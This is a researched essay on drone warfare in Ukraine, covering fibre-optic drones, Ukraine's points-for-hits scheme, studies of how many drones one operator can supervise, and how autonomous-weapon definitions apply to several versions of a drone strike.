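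Russia was the first to use the drones widely. According to Molloy, Beskrestnov documented the Russian version in March 2024 and Ukrainians copied it a week later. One of Molloy's interviewees said his company had built one in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. The drones badly damaged Ukrainian supply lines in Russia's Kursk region. The Atlantic Council, an American policy institute, reports that they contributed to Ukraine losing 25% more vehicles there than Russia.

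The range of fibre-optic drones has grown quickly. Molloy puts the typical range in January 2026 at 15 to 25 kilometres and cites later cases of 40 to 50, with Russian crews reportedly trying for 65. RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) also mentions 50-kilometre cables. Most attacks are at much shorter distances. Watling found in Ukrainian military statistics for 2025 that most FPV kills took place within three kilometres of the Ukrainian front line, on either side.

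A longer cable extends the drone's range but needs a heavier spool, which leaves less capacity for explosives and makes the drone clumsier. A thicker cable is less likely to snap but is also heavier, as the Ukrainian drone unit Taifun explains in *Fiber-Optic Drones*. Pilots can't easily circle a target or double back without tangling the cable. In the woods of Kursk, Russian pilots had to fly so slowly to protect the cable that Ukrainian soldiers could shoot the drones down with shotguns. Jajcay, who never used fibre-optic drones himself, heard that one with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio model. Several pilots he spoke to resisted using them.

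Ukraine has also struggled to make enough reliable drones. In *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), a soldier told Ukrainska Pravda that his unit had risked a vehicle and its crew to swap a faulty batch for working ones.

Where a cable will reach, an army can avoid jamming and keep a person steering, which weakens the case for drones that finish an attack alone. Many pilots would prefer to keep steering, and Watling's interviewees saw little use for terminal guidance against most targets as long as they had a video picture. But each cable connects one drone to one pilot, so it doesn't ease the shortage of people. It doesn't make the pilot safe either, since Watling reports that Russian forces find and strike both pilots who use cables and those who use radio.

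### Whether a screen makes killing easier

In 2010 Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned that drone operators who sat thousands of miles from the battlefield and saw it only on screens might develop a "PlayStation mentality" to killing. The worry rests on an old observation that most people would find it harder to stab someone than to bomb a person they couldn't see. If distance weakens this reluctance, someone who kills from another continent, in no danger, should feel very little of it.

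The French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou took the argument further in *Drone Theory*, first published in French in 2013. He recognised that drone crews, unlike earlier bomber crews, can watch their victims closely from far away. But he thought this closeness was one-sided, because the crew sees enough to aim, though seldom a face, and the victim can't see the crew. Chamayou also distrusted press reports of traumatised drone crews. He thought they made remote killing seem more honourable by portraying the killers as psychologically wounded.

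The crews of large American drones may watch a man for days, learn his routine and see his children, then kill him and keep the camera on the spot to count the bodies. They drive home at the end of the shift. Wayne Chappelle, a US Air Force psychologist, and his colleagues surveyed 1,084 of these operators. *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms in United States Air Force drone operators* (2014) reported that 4.3% had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with cited rates of 10% to 18% among troops returning from deployment.

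A second survey by the same group, published the same year, found high levels of distress in about 11% of 1,094 crew members. They mostly blamed too few staff, rotating shifts and long hours. About half of those invited took part, and anyone who feared losing permission to fly had a reason to play down symptoms.

These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that drone crews treat killing as a game and feel nothing. They also don't support the opposite claim, that drone crews suffer more than troops in the field because they watch their victims closely. Distress about night shifts isn't evidence of guilt about killing. The surveys don't directly test Alston's warning, because he was worried about how readily operators would fire, and the surveys measured how they felt later. An operator could fire too readily and still suffer for it. A proper test would compare decisions to fire from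 different distances, with similar targets and orders.

Pilots of FPV drones work in very different conditions. Condor's pilots sometimes operated only 1,500 feet (about 460 metres) from the front line. Russian forces search for pilots and attack them, and RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* describes a rapid rise in casualties among Ukrainian drone operators. Alston's description of killing from complete safety does not fit these pilots. Chappelle's rates can't be applied to them either, because they may also have lived through shelling and lost friends.

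These pilots also see their victims from much closer. The Washington Post describes a video from April 2026 in which a Russian soldier in a field notices a drone only when it has almost reached him. He throws his hands above his head and starts to run, and the video cuts out. A second drone then films his body and zooms in on his face. The soldier could not see the pilot, but the pilot could watch him react to the drone, which makes the encounter more direct than the one Chamayou described. The video also shows how little time a pilot has to judge whether raised hands mean surrender or panic.

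Seeing the victim clearly does not guarantee restraint. The Institute for the Study of War collected Ukrainian official reports of Russian FPV strikes on civilian targets between August and December 2025. The list is a sample and comes from one side of the war. But a pilot watching live video of a civilian car has much less excuse for misidentifying the target than a distant artillery crew does. If some crews attack civilians they can see, orders or hatred may matter more than distance. A pilot wearing goggles has a chance to recognise a mistake and turn away, but the pilot and the commanders decide whether to use it.

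### Points for confirmed hits

The comparison with video games became more literal when Ukraine began rewarding drone units with points. The scheme, called Army of Drones Bonus or ePoints, was first tried in August 2024, according to the Ukrainian news outlet NV. To claim a hit, a unit uploads video of it to DELTA, the military's shared digital map of the battlefield. The Washington Post reports that each claim needs at least two videos. Once officials confirm the hit, the unit receives points to spend on drones, ground robots or electronic warfare equipment in an online catalogue called Brave1 Market, and a state agency pays the manufacturer.

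The full list of point values is secret, but Andrii Hrytseniuk, who runs the government agency behind the catalogue, told Janes that a unit earned 12 points for an enemy casualty, 20 for immobilising a tank and 40 for destroying one. Mills writes in *How warfare has been 'gamified' in Ukraine* that capturing a soldier earns ten times as many points as killing one.

The Defence Ministry changes the point values to steer units toward the targets it considers most urgent. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* lists several changes. In September 2025 the ministry doubled the points for hitting soldiers, because Russia was attacking with small groups of infantry. In April 2026 it made enemy drone operators worth twice as many points as infantry. In December 2026 it announced that short-range air defence units would earn five times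 the usual points for shooting down Russia's new jet-powered attack drones.

Hrytseniuk sums up the idea as "The more you destroy, the more you receive." Defenders of the scheme argue that it gets equipment quickly to the crews who use it best and lets soldiers choose what works in their sector. In August 2026 the ministry said that more than 400 units had received about 500,000 items in the market's first year, from orders worth $1 billion. Mölling adds in *Kampfdrohnen per Klick* that soldiers receive no personal prize money and that the army's regular supplies continue.

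The journalist Simon Shuster wrote that the scheme had reportedly doubled the number of kills by drone units. This is weak evidence that the scheme works, because Ukraine was also building more drones and training more pilots, and Russia was sending more infantry forward on foot. Units that earn points for filmed hits will also film more of them, so the recorded total could rise even if the actual number of kills did not.

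In *Gamified War in Ukraine*, Al-Majdalani (2026) bases his criticism on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their goal. Units might pursue targets that earn many points but matter little, send several drones after something another team has already hit, or neglect less visible work. He presents these as risks and does not count cases. Jajcay's team did mostly hit targets that others had struck first, but he attributes this to commanders who had FPV drones and wanted to use them, and does not mention points. The ministry has answered part of the criticism by giving points for reconnaissance, supply and the evacuation of wounded soldiers by robot.

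The scheme can also be unfair. Mölling points out that a unit with fewer points may need equipment just as badly. A team that faces heavy jamming will score fewer hits and earn fewer replacements, even though it loses more drones. The scheme also depends on the state paying its bills. In mid-2026 a change in the budget law delayed payments to manufacturers, and some small companies had trouble paying wages, Censor.NET reported in *State owes manufacturers hundreds of millions of hryvnias for "E-points"*.

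Shuster's article also raises the worry that scoring kills could make soldiers indifferent to them. The scheme awards points for deaths, and the ministry publishes rankings of units. But the crews are fighting an invasion, and the points earn them equipment that may keep them alive, so it would be hard to separate the influence of the points from the motives they already have. The required video creates a record of each strike, which could help investigators and could also be used to train targeting software. However, a crew that had killed someone unlawfully would have good reason not to submit the video.

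Much of what units buy is for defence. According to Censor.NET's *Military has ordered over 590,000 UAVs through Brave1 Market* (2026), soldiers ordered interceptors, which attack other drones, more often than any other type in the first nine months of the year. FPV attack drones came second.

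## One operator and many drones

An FPV pilot can fly only one drone at a time, and Jajcay's team added a navigator to each flight. To keep 100 such drones in the air at once, an army would need at least 100 trained pilots near the front, where the other side hunts them. A highly skilled pilot takes months to train, so factories can increase drone production much faster than schools can turn out good pilots. Beyond a certain point, an army can fly more drones at once only if people stop steering them one by one.

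### Supervisory control and fan-out

In 1967, the engineers William Ferrell and Thomas Sheridan described supervisory control as an alternative to steering remotely operated arms in space, where long signal delays make constant correction impractical. Under supervisory control, a computer at the remote site makes the small corrections, and the operator steps in when something goes wrong.

A drone operator can use supervisory control at several levels. At the simplest level, the operator gives a drone a list of points to fly through. The operator can also assign a broader task, such as searching a building, and let software work out the route, or assign one task to a whole group and let software decide which drone does what. Broader orders save the operator work because they leave more decisions to software.

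Fan-out is the number of machines one operator can handle at once. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, computer scientists at Brigham Young University, proposed the measure in 2003. They based it on how long a robot can work unattended and how long each intervention takes. Mary Cummings and a colleague, Mitchell, added the time a drone spends waiting for attention in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008). The formula is then:

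FO = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

FO is the fan-out. NT, or neglect time, is how long a drone can work alone before it needs attention. IT is how long each intervention takes, and WT is how long the drone waits for it. The 1 at the end stands for the drone the operator is currently handling.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 15 seconds. If no drone has to wait, one person can handle 60/15 + 1 = 5 drones. The operator spends 15 seconds on each of the other four and returns to the first just as its 60 seconds run out. If each drone also waits 15 seconds for attention, the number falls to 60/30 + 1 = 3. If better software lets each drone work alone for 180 seconds, with the same wait, the number rises to 180/30 + 1 = 7.

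A better display can raise the fan-out by shortening interventions and waits, but a person still needs time to find the drone and understand its problem. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (Hussein, Ghignone and colleagues, 2018) cites research in which people could take up to seven seconds just to return to a task after an interruption. With seven-second interventions and no waiting, the operator in the example could handle nine drones. With the original interventions and waits, the operator could handle 61 if each drone could work alone for half an hour. Controlling large numbers of drones therefore depends mainly on letting them act alone for longer.

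An operator who returns to a drone after half an hour also has to work out what it has been doing. Cummings and Mitchell counted this lost awareness as a form of waiting, since a drone in trouble waits until somebody notices. When they included waiting times in a simulation, the number of drones they predicted one person could control fell by up to 67%, mostly because of lost awareness. In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) treated the way an operator divides attention among robots as something to measure separately, since an operator can be quick with each drone and still attend to the wrong one.

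The formula also relies on averages. If ten drones each need help every five minutes, at different times, one operator can deal with them in turn, but if a jammer cuts off all ten at once, nine have to wait.

Giving orders to groups of drones can avoid some of the work of controlling each one. Hussein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people directed simulated robots by selecting groups or placing beacons, and the number of instructions hardly changed with the size of the swarm. In another study they cite, the workload of people controlling drones individually rose with the number of drones. An operator who commands a group has one task to watch instead of 20 aircraft, but depends on software to divide the task sensibly and report anything important that a single drone finds.

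### A hundred robots and one headset

DARPA's programme Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) tried this with real robots in six field exercises at US Army training sites built to resemble towns. One of the two lead teams, headed by the company Raytheon BBN, gave its "swarm commander" a VR headset. Julie Adams of Oregon State University and two colleagues measured how hard the commanders had to work in the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

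The headset showed a miniature of the town, like the sand tables officers once used to plan battles. The commander could enlarge, turn and drag it with two hand controllers. Small symbols marked the drones and wheeled robots, and pointing at one brought up its battery level and current task. The team chose VR because a flat map doesn't show the sides of buildings or how high a drone is flying. To limit motion sickness, the view stayed mostly still unless the commander moved it.

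The commander stood in an upstairs room with no view of the robots and, unlike an infantry soldier in a headset, did not have to watch the street. The equipment was still delicate. Cold had affected the hand controllers in an earlier exercise, so the commanders warmed them inside their clothes.

Before each mission the team wrote a plan in phases, and the commander chose when to start each phase. The commander could also point at a building and order a search. Software then picked nearby drones with suitable cameras, and the drones planned their own routes. Fresh drones could replace those with low batteries. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares this to a quarterback selecting a play and making small adjustments.

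On 16 November one commander began with 91 real vehicles and sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated vehicles, which looked and behaved much like real ones in the headset. The commander deployed 103 different vehicles in all, so at least 12 were simulated, and the 103 were not necessarily all moving at the same time. Two days later the team set out 140 real vehicles and added 50 simulated ones, but two commanders split the area.

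To estimate workload, the researchers recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds an algorithm turned these measurements into a score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 scores, 377 (about 3%) reached that level. The share was 16% (70 of 432) during a 35-minute period on 16 November, when visitors were watching and the commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

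Workload depended on more than the number of vehicles. The longest spell of overload, just over four minutes, came the next day, while the team was restarting its systems after network failures and the commander's orders weren't getting through. Later that day some drones crashed in high wind, and the commander struggled to recall the others because the headset wasn't showing their positions. One commander described feeling "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose vehicles. In one session the commander had to select only simulated drones by hand, because launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the crew outside. Such failures shorten the time drones can work alone and lengthen each intervention, and they affect many drones at once.

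Adams and colleagues studied only two commanders, both of whom had helped develop the system and been on the project since 2017, so the results can't show how a soldier with a few weeks' training would manage. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload with an average from a model of a different task, supervising one simulated drone. The score therefore couldn't reflect moments when a commander had too much to look at, which is probably the main risk with 100 vehicles. The noise meter also failed in every session. On the other hand, stress raised the commanders' heart rates and probably made their physical workload look higher than it was. The 3% figure could therefore be too high or too low.

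The exercise also made targets easy to identify. Printed tags, similar to QR codes, stood for enemies, civilians and explosives. A drone identified each one by reading the tag and looking up its number in a table. As in SIMNET, nobody had to interpret blurred pictures.

Other people also did much of the work, placing the vehicles, watching for accidents and changing drone batteries that lasted only 10 to 20 minutes. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that split the work among five roles. The commander planned the mission, and a separate operator controlled the swarm directly. Operators could also direct a swarm without VR. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes an OFFSET interface in which users drew on a touch surface to show where they wanted the robots to spread out.

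OFFSET is good evidence that one expert can direct about 100 small vehicles, some of them simulated, when software chooses the vehicles and their routes. It provides little evidence about whether one person can check what 100 vehicles have found.

### Losing track of individual drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tests what an operator knows about the drones. It uses a newer system that shows a three-dimensional miniature of a city through a commercial mixed-reality headset. In seven-minute sessions, six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings. The drones flew themselves, but the pilots could redraw a route or take over one drone by hand when it lost its satellite position.

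The researchers paused each session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why. On questions about the drones' condition, the pilots averaged 0.86 out of 1 with 5 drones, 0.63 with 10 and 0.61 with 15. Their scores on the progress of the inspection fell much less, from 0.76 to 0.70. The workload they reported rose from 4.2 to 5.8 and then 6.3 on a ten-point scale. With the larger fleets, the pilots still had a fair idea of how the job was going but had lost track of individual drones. That may be acceptable in a building inspection, but an armed drone that nobody is watching could hit the wrong house.

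Before the main experiment, Xu and colleagues had calculated a fan-out of 10.6 using a version of the formula without waiting time. They estimated that each drone would need an average of 25 seconds of attention about every 263 seconds. Yet operators' awareness of the drones had already dropped sharply at ten. The researchers call 10.6 an upper bound because delays and poor video would lengthen interventions outside a simulator, and they consider 5 to 10 drones more practical. One pilot said, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator."

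The larger fleets covered more inspection points in total. Multiplying the average per drone by the fleet size gives about 198 points with 5 drones, 382 with 10 and 482 with 15. The site had only 532, so the biggest fleet may also have begun to run out of points to inspect. With 5 drones, several pilots improved routes and took control more often, while with 15 the pilots mostly left the drones to the autopilot and responded to alarms. Six pilots are too few to establish a general limit, but the change in their behaviour fits the formula, because they handled more drones by leaving each one alone for longer.

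An interface can need fewer orders and still be slower. In *Omnipotent Virtual Giant for Remote Human-Swarm Interaction* (Jang, Hu and colleagues, 2019), ten people in VR distributed 50 simulated ground robots among three areas. They averaged 27.5 actions and 270 seconds when they could only pick up robots and put them down elsewhere, compared with 21.4 actions and 313 seconds when they could also draw virtual walls to guide the robots. Switching between the two methods seems to have taken more time than the walls saved.

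### Steering a swarm with the body

In another approach, a person still steers, but controls the whole swarm as if it were one aircraft. *Body-Motion Control of a Simulated Aerial Swarm from a First-Person View* (Chen, Giannoli and Floreano, 2026) tested this with 14 people and a simulated swarm of 15 drones. Participants saw through the camera of a drone at the back. They leaned to move the swarm forward, backward or sideways, raised their hands to make it climb, and moved their hands apart to spread the drones out. Turning their heads turned the view. Software kept the drones in formation and pushed them away from obstacles.

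Each participant flew the swarm through courses of seven gates, making two recorded runs with body movements and two with an ordinary drone transmitter. They finished 19.4% faster with body movements, an average saving of 22 seconds, and 13 of the 14 were faster. The researchers found no difference in the number of crashes or in how close the swarm passed to the centre of the gates. All 14 found body control more physically demanding, and they were divided about which method they preferred.

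The researchers fitted the body controls to each person's range of movement and smoothed the commands, but did neither for the transmitter, so part of the gain may come from those adjustments. People also tended to lower their hands when they leaned forward, which made the swarm descend until they corrected it.

This is much closer to FPV piloting than to supervisory control. The operator can't ignore the swarm for a minute, so calling this a fan-out of 15 would be misleading. The method might suit a short flight through a gap, but a swarm that has to stay together under one pilot can't search 15 buildings at once. Barclay and Jerath (2024), in *Human-Guided Swarms*, tried a compromise. A person with two VR controllers nudged 16 simulated drones through a narrow canyon that the drones could not navigate on their own. A software setting determined how strongly the drones followed the person's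 hands rather than their own flocking rules.

### Headsets compared with ordinary screens

Few of these experiments show whether a headset is better than a screen. The OFFSET commanders and the pilots using FleetScape always wore headsets. The people in the body-control experiment wore the same headset with both sets of controls, so their 19.4% gain doesn't measure the effect of VR.

Two direct comparisons found that VR improved situational awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. Hussein and colleagues report a study by Ruiz and others in which VR glasses gave operators of several drones better awareness than a standard screen but increased their workload. A large immersive screen gave the highest awareness and the lowest mental load. In *Multi-Robot Interfaces and Operator Situational Awareness* (2017), Roldán and colleagues tested 24 operators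 supervising simulated firefighting robots and found that VR improved awareness without increasing workload.

Immersive displays can therefore give operators better awareness than ordinary screens, but the results for workload conflict. The advantage in awareness is plausible because an operator with a three-dimensional view doesn't have to work out heights and directions from a flat map. It could also increase fan-out, since lost awareness was the main cause of waiting in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation. In the worked example, a display that removed all waiting would raise the number of drones from three to five. Neither comparison shows that a headset would achieve this, or that its wearer would identify targets more accurately. The immersive screen's results also suggest that a command post may be able to get the benefits without headsets.

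### Pointing a drone through goggles

Soldiers already use a system from the Israeli company XTEND that falls between FPV piloting and supervision. The operator wears goggles that show the drone's live video and holds a controller in one hand. The operator points at a place in the picture, such as an open window, and software flies the drone there, so the operator doesn't have to balance it with two sticks. Israel's Defence Ministry said in 2020 that its forces had used the system against incendiary devices flown from Gaza, and announced a joint trial with the Pentagon. XTEND has since announced a Pentagon contract for armed drones that can fly inside buildings.

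A drone that holds its position mainly reduces the skill its operator needs. Unlike with Jajcay's FPV drones, the operator can stop to look at a room, and someone without a racing pilot's reflexes can fly through a doorway. Holding position also lengthens the neglect time from almost nothing to as long as the drone can safely hover, so one person could leave a drone watching a stairwell while directing another.

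XTEND promotes its software as a way for one person to command several drones, but a company's claim is weaker evidence than a published trial. Inside a building, the operator may need to look carefully at each new room, which would keep interventions long even if flying became easier. An operator who chooses every doorway and target also remains closely involved in the attack, even though software does most of the flying.

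### Orders from the brain

DARPA has also paid for research on controlling aircraft with signals from the brain. In 2015 its director revealed that Jan Scheuermann, a paralysed woman with electrodes implanted in her brain, had flown a simulated F-35 fighter. Defense One reported in 2018 that another paralysed volunteer, Nathan Copeland, had used an implant to control three simulated aircraft at once, and that the system could send signals back to his brain. Both volunteers needed surgery, and neither experiment tested control of real armed drones in combat or showed that an implant was faster than a stick or a spoken order. A later DARPA programme, Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology, aimed to build devices that healthy soldiers could use without an operation, and DARPA named control of drone swarms as a possible use. Even a device that worked perfectly would mainly shorten the time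 it takes to give an order. The operator would still have to look at what the drone had found and decide what to do.

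## When a drone counts as an autonomous weapon

The main definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on whether a person or software chooses the target, so XTEND's and OFFSET's drones do not qualify just because software does most of the flying. The definitions cover a drone that searches an area for any military truck to attack, but not one that a pilot steers into a truck. They are harder to apply when a drone finishes an attack after losing its link to the operator, or when a software agent runs the search and a person approves each strike.

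### Three definitions

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by ...", according to the text in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons with a person "on the loop", who can watch and override them. The department first published its definition in 2012, in Directive 3000.09, and revised the directive in January 2023. The revision changed "human operator" to "operator", but it defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out, so the change makes little difference.

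The directive has a separate category for semi-autonomous weapons, which may attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the directive's examples of such groups, which include a particular formation of enemy tanks. It adds that the directive doesn't explain how narrowly an operator must define a group.

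The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Someone activates the weapon, its sensors compare what they detect with a general description of a target, and a match triggers the strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the user may therefore not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when and where.

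The newest definition of a lethal autonomous weapons system covers one or more weapons that can together identify, select and engage a target with force, without human intervention, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). It comes from the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), which works under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group adopted the text by consensus on the night of 4 September 2026. The text is not binding, but Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that all 128 states in the treaty had agreed to it.

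The definition has two additions, both already in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person has set the parameters of its targets, or if its user employs it only to damage objects. A drone that destroys an empty truck is therefore not exempt just because nobody died.

Shortly before the group adopted the text, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained how he understood it. According to a United Nations transcript, he said that the group had considered and rejected wording based on a weapon's purpose or main function, and that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing."

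All three definitions cover the decision and the strike, two of the five steps of an attack. The UN text also includes identification. None of them covers flying, so a drone can take off, navigate and land by itself without being an autonomous weapon. An autonomous weapon also doesn't have to fly, and can be a gun fixed to the deck of a ship.

The experts argued for two years about the word "identify", dropping it in May 2025 and restoring it that December. If the definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, a manufacturer could give a person a token part in identification and claim that the weapon falls outside it. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, argued in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) for going back to "select and engage". In his view, selection already includes identification, and people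 always do some of both, if only by describing the kind of target they want.

### One strike on a truck, in five versions

Suppose that soldiers suspect there is an enemy truck behind a hill. They could attack it with drones in at least five ways:

1. A pilot steers a drone to the truck and keeps control until impact.
2. A pilot finds the truck and marks it. The link then fails, and the drone finishes the attack alone.
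3. Software finds the truck and proposes a strike, which a soldier wearing a headset approves.
4. A soldier gives the job to a software agent, which sends out several drones. Each drone asks the soldier before it strikes.
5. A soldier sets an area, a period of time and a class of target, such as military trucks. The drones choose what to hit.

The table applies the definitions to these versions. The classifications are interpretations, since the definitions do not mention these examples.

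| Version | Who chooses the truck | Defense Department | ICRC | UN text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Steered to impact | The pilot | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
| 2. Finishes alone | The pilot, before the link fails | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous if it hits the marked truck | Not autonomous, but states disagreed about delays |
| 3. Proposed and approved | The soldier, on software's advice | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous, unless it can also strike without approval |
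| 4. Agent with approvals | The soldier, from what the agent finds | Probably semi-autonomous | Probably not autonomous | Unclear |
| 5. Area and class | The drones | Autonomous | Autonomous | Autonomous |

Version 1 is ordinary FPV piloting. In version 3, software performs the first two steps of the attack, possibly badly, but the attack goes no further until a person accepts this truck as a target. The definitions do not require the person to examine the truck carefully first.

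In version 5, the soldier has decided that military trucks in the area are lawful targets, but the drone's software decides whether the object in front of its camera is one of them or, for example, a farmer's lorry. Sari gives the example of a mobile rocket launcher, which is plainly a military target, but it still has to be determined whether a sensor has detected a launcher or another kind of vehicle. He calls this step individuation and argues that nobody can complete it before launch, because there is no particular object to check until the drone finds one.

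The ICRC, by contrast, treats each strike as an attack that begins at activation, so the user must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might make will be lawful. A soldier using version 5 could perhaps meet this test for an hour over an empty training area, but hardly for a day over a road that civilians use. The ICRC (2026) also wants a treaty to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. An army truck would probably qualify, but a civilian lorry that an army has borrowed to carry shells would not, since only its use makes it a target.

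Versions 3 and 5 may involve the same drone, because if the request for approval is a software setting, someone can switch it off. The Altius, an Anduril drone that can recognise and track targets, illustrates this. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but in 2023 its chief executive said the operator still made the final decision to attack. Just Security concludes that the Altius could be an autonomous weapon and that its users reportedly run it as a semi-autonomous one.

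By that reasoning, a weapon's category depends partly on the orders its users follow. The UN chair's reading seems stricter, because a drone capable of version 5 remains so even while its owner uses it for version 3. But the UN text also has an exception for targets that people have chosen, which depends on how they use the weapon in a particular attack. The capability rule and this exception lead to different classifications for a drone with an approval setting.

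### When the pilot's choice gets old

In version 2, a pilot has picked out an individual truck, so the drone is semi-autonomous in the Defense Department's terms. It also falls under the UN exception, as do "fire-and-forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch toward a target their crew has picked. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) records that some governments feared the exception would make the definition too narrow.

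This version is hard because of the time that can pass between the pilot's decision and the strike. Suppose the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the truck. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone arrives 18 seconds later, and a truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour has moved 200 metres. The pilot's decision is still a good guide to what the drone will hit. It is a poorer guide if the drone has to search for 20 minutes, even though the pilot chose the target in both cases, because the truck could be 13 kilometres away or parked beside a clinic, and another truck could be standing in its place.

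At the last UN session, Ireland called the exception a "loophole", arguing that the operator's original assessment becomes less reliable the longer a weapon operates and the further it travels. Brazil proposed wording that would take account of the moment and circumstances of the attack. According to a United Nations transcript, another delegation objected that the essential question was who had determined the target, and that a person who picks a specific target has already made the critical judgement.

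That objection holds as long as the drone can tell the chosen truck from every other truck. If it loses sight of the truck behind some trees and locks on to a similar one, the software has chosen the second truck, whatever the pilot intended. Terminal guidance over the last few hundred metres rarely gives a drone much opportunity to do this, but a drone that can search again for a lost target is much closer to version 5.

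Groups of targets cause the same difficulty. In a scenario from Just Security, a brigade launches a swarm at a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for them one by one, or who would be responsible for a mistake if they did.

Bangladesh thought the word order mattered. A "specific group of targets" might let software select individual targets within a category, whereas in a "group of specific targets" a person has selected each one. The chair kept the first wording but explained that the attackers must have determined the group themselves, for example by identifying a particular formation. The exception does not apply if they name only a class and the weapon selects targets within it. This explanation adequately covers "any truck in this valley",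 but it doesn't resolve the case of the tanks that were a particular formation when someone chose them and later scattered.

### When an agent chooses what to show

In version 4, the agent decides where to search, which drones to send and which of the objects they find to report to the soldier. Each drone needs a person's approval before it strikes, so a person is in the loop for every attack, which seems to satisfy the definitions easily. But if the agent finds six vehicles and reports one, the soldier approves or rejects a strike on that one without knowing about the other five.

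Sari describes selection as a series of many stages, each of which removes some candidates. At the end of a planned NATO operation, someone confirms that the object about to be hit is the one that earlier stages approved. The soldier in version 4 performs something like this last check, after the agent has done most of the filtering. Under the directive's wording, the soldier has still selected an individual target. Whether that is a real choice depends on what the headset shows and how often the soldier refuses.

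It is also unclear whether the definitions cover the agent, which carries no explosive and may run on a computer far from the drones. The UN text covers weapons and technological components that work together, which could include an agent. The directive concerns weapon systems, and according to Just Security, it is unclear where software that plans and carries out several steps would fit. If the agent counts as part of the weapon, removing the approval step would turn the combination into version 5. If it doesn't, each drone might count as an ordinary munition attacking the target it was given.

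The soldier could also give a broader approval, such as "yes, all the trucks behind that hill". If the drones have shown the soldier four trucks, the approval covers that specific group. If a fifth arrives and the agent adds it, the agent is treating the approval as covering a class of target, and the soldier may not notice. A designer could prevent this by tying each approval to particular objects and making it expire after a minute or two.

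So far version 4 is only Rivet's plan, and The Vanguard USA points out that the Army has announced no requirement for it.

### Terminal guidance

Version 2 relies on terminal guidance, which is useful because FPV pilots often lose their link in the last seconds of an attack. In a simple design, the pilot places a box around the target in the video, and software stores the pattern of light and dark inside it. The software then searches each new frame near the target's last position for the best match. It measures how far the target is from where it should appear and turns that error into a steering command. All of this runs on the drone's own camera and computer, so the drone needs no radio signal.

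A drone can lock on to a target only if the target is large enough in the picture. In a 640-pixel-wide picture from a camera with a 90-degree field of view, a six-metre truck seen from the side covers about four pixels at 500 metres and about 19 at 100 metres. Four pixels hardly form a pattern, so a drone with a cheap camera has to be close before it can lock on. A better camera extends the distance but adds to the price of an aircraft that flies only once.

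Simple trackers follow a visual pattern without recognising the object it represents. Smoke or a branch can hide the target, and the truck looks larger and changes shape as the drone approaches. If the software updates its stored pattern poorly, the box can slide off the truck and on to the road beside it. Engineers can add software that recognises trucks, which helps the drone find its target again. The same software can also find other trucks, so the improvement that makes version 2 more reliable supplies much of what version 5 needs.

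Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American research institute, wrote in 2025 that autonomous navigation could raise the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit would take one or two drones instead of about seven. Her figures are estimates and did not come from a controlled trial.

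Jajcay's records allow a rough check of Bondar's figures. Jajcay's team hit its target on 43% of flights and lost another 31% to enemy jamming. If terminal guidance had saved every jammed flight, the team would have succeeded 74% of the time, which is within Bondar's range. That is close to the most the technology could have achieved against jamming, because jammers can cut the link before the pilot has found anything to mark, and some of the saved drones would have carried charges that failed to explode. The improvement would also have been smaller than the one Bondar describes, since Jajcay's team started well above 10–20%. However, terminal guidance might also have saved some flights in which the pilot missed.

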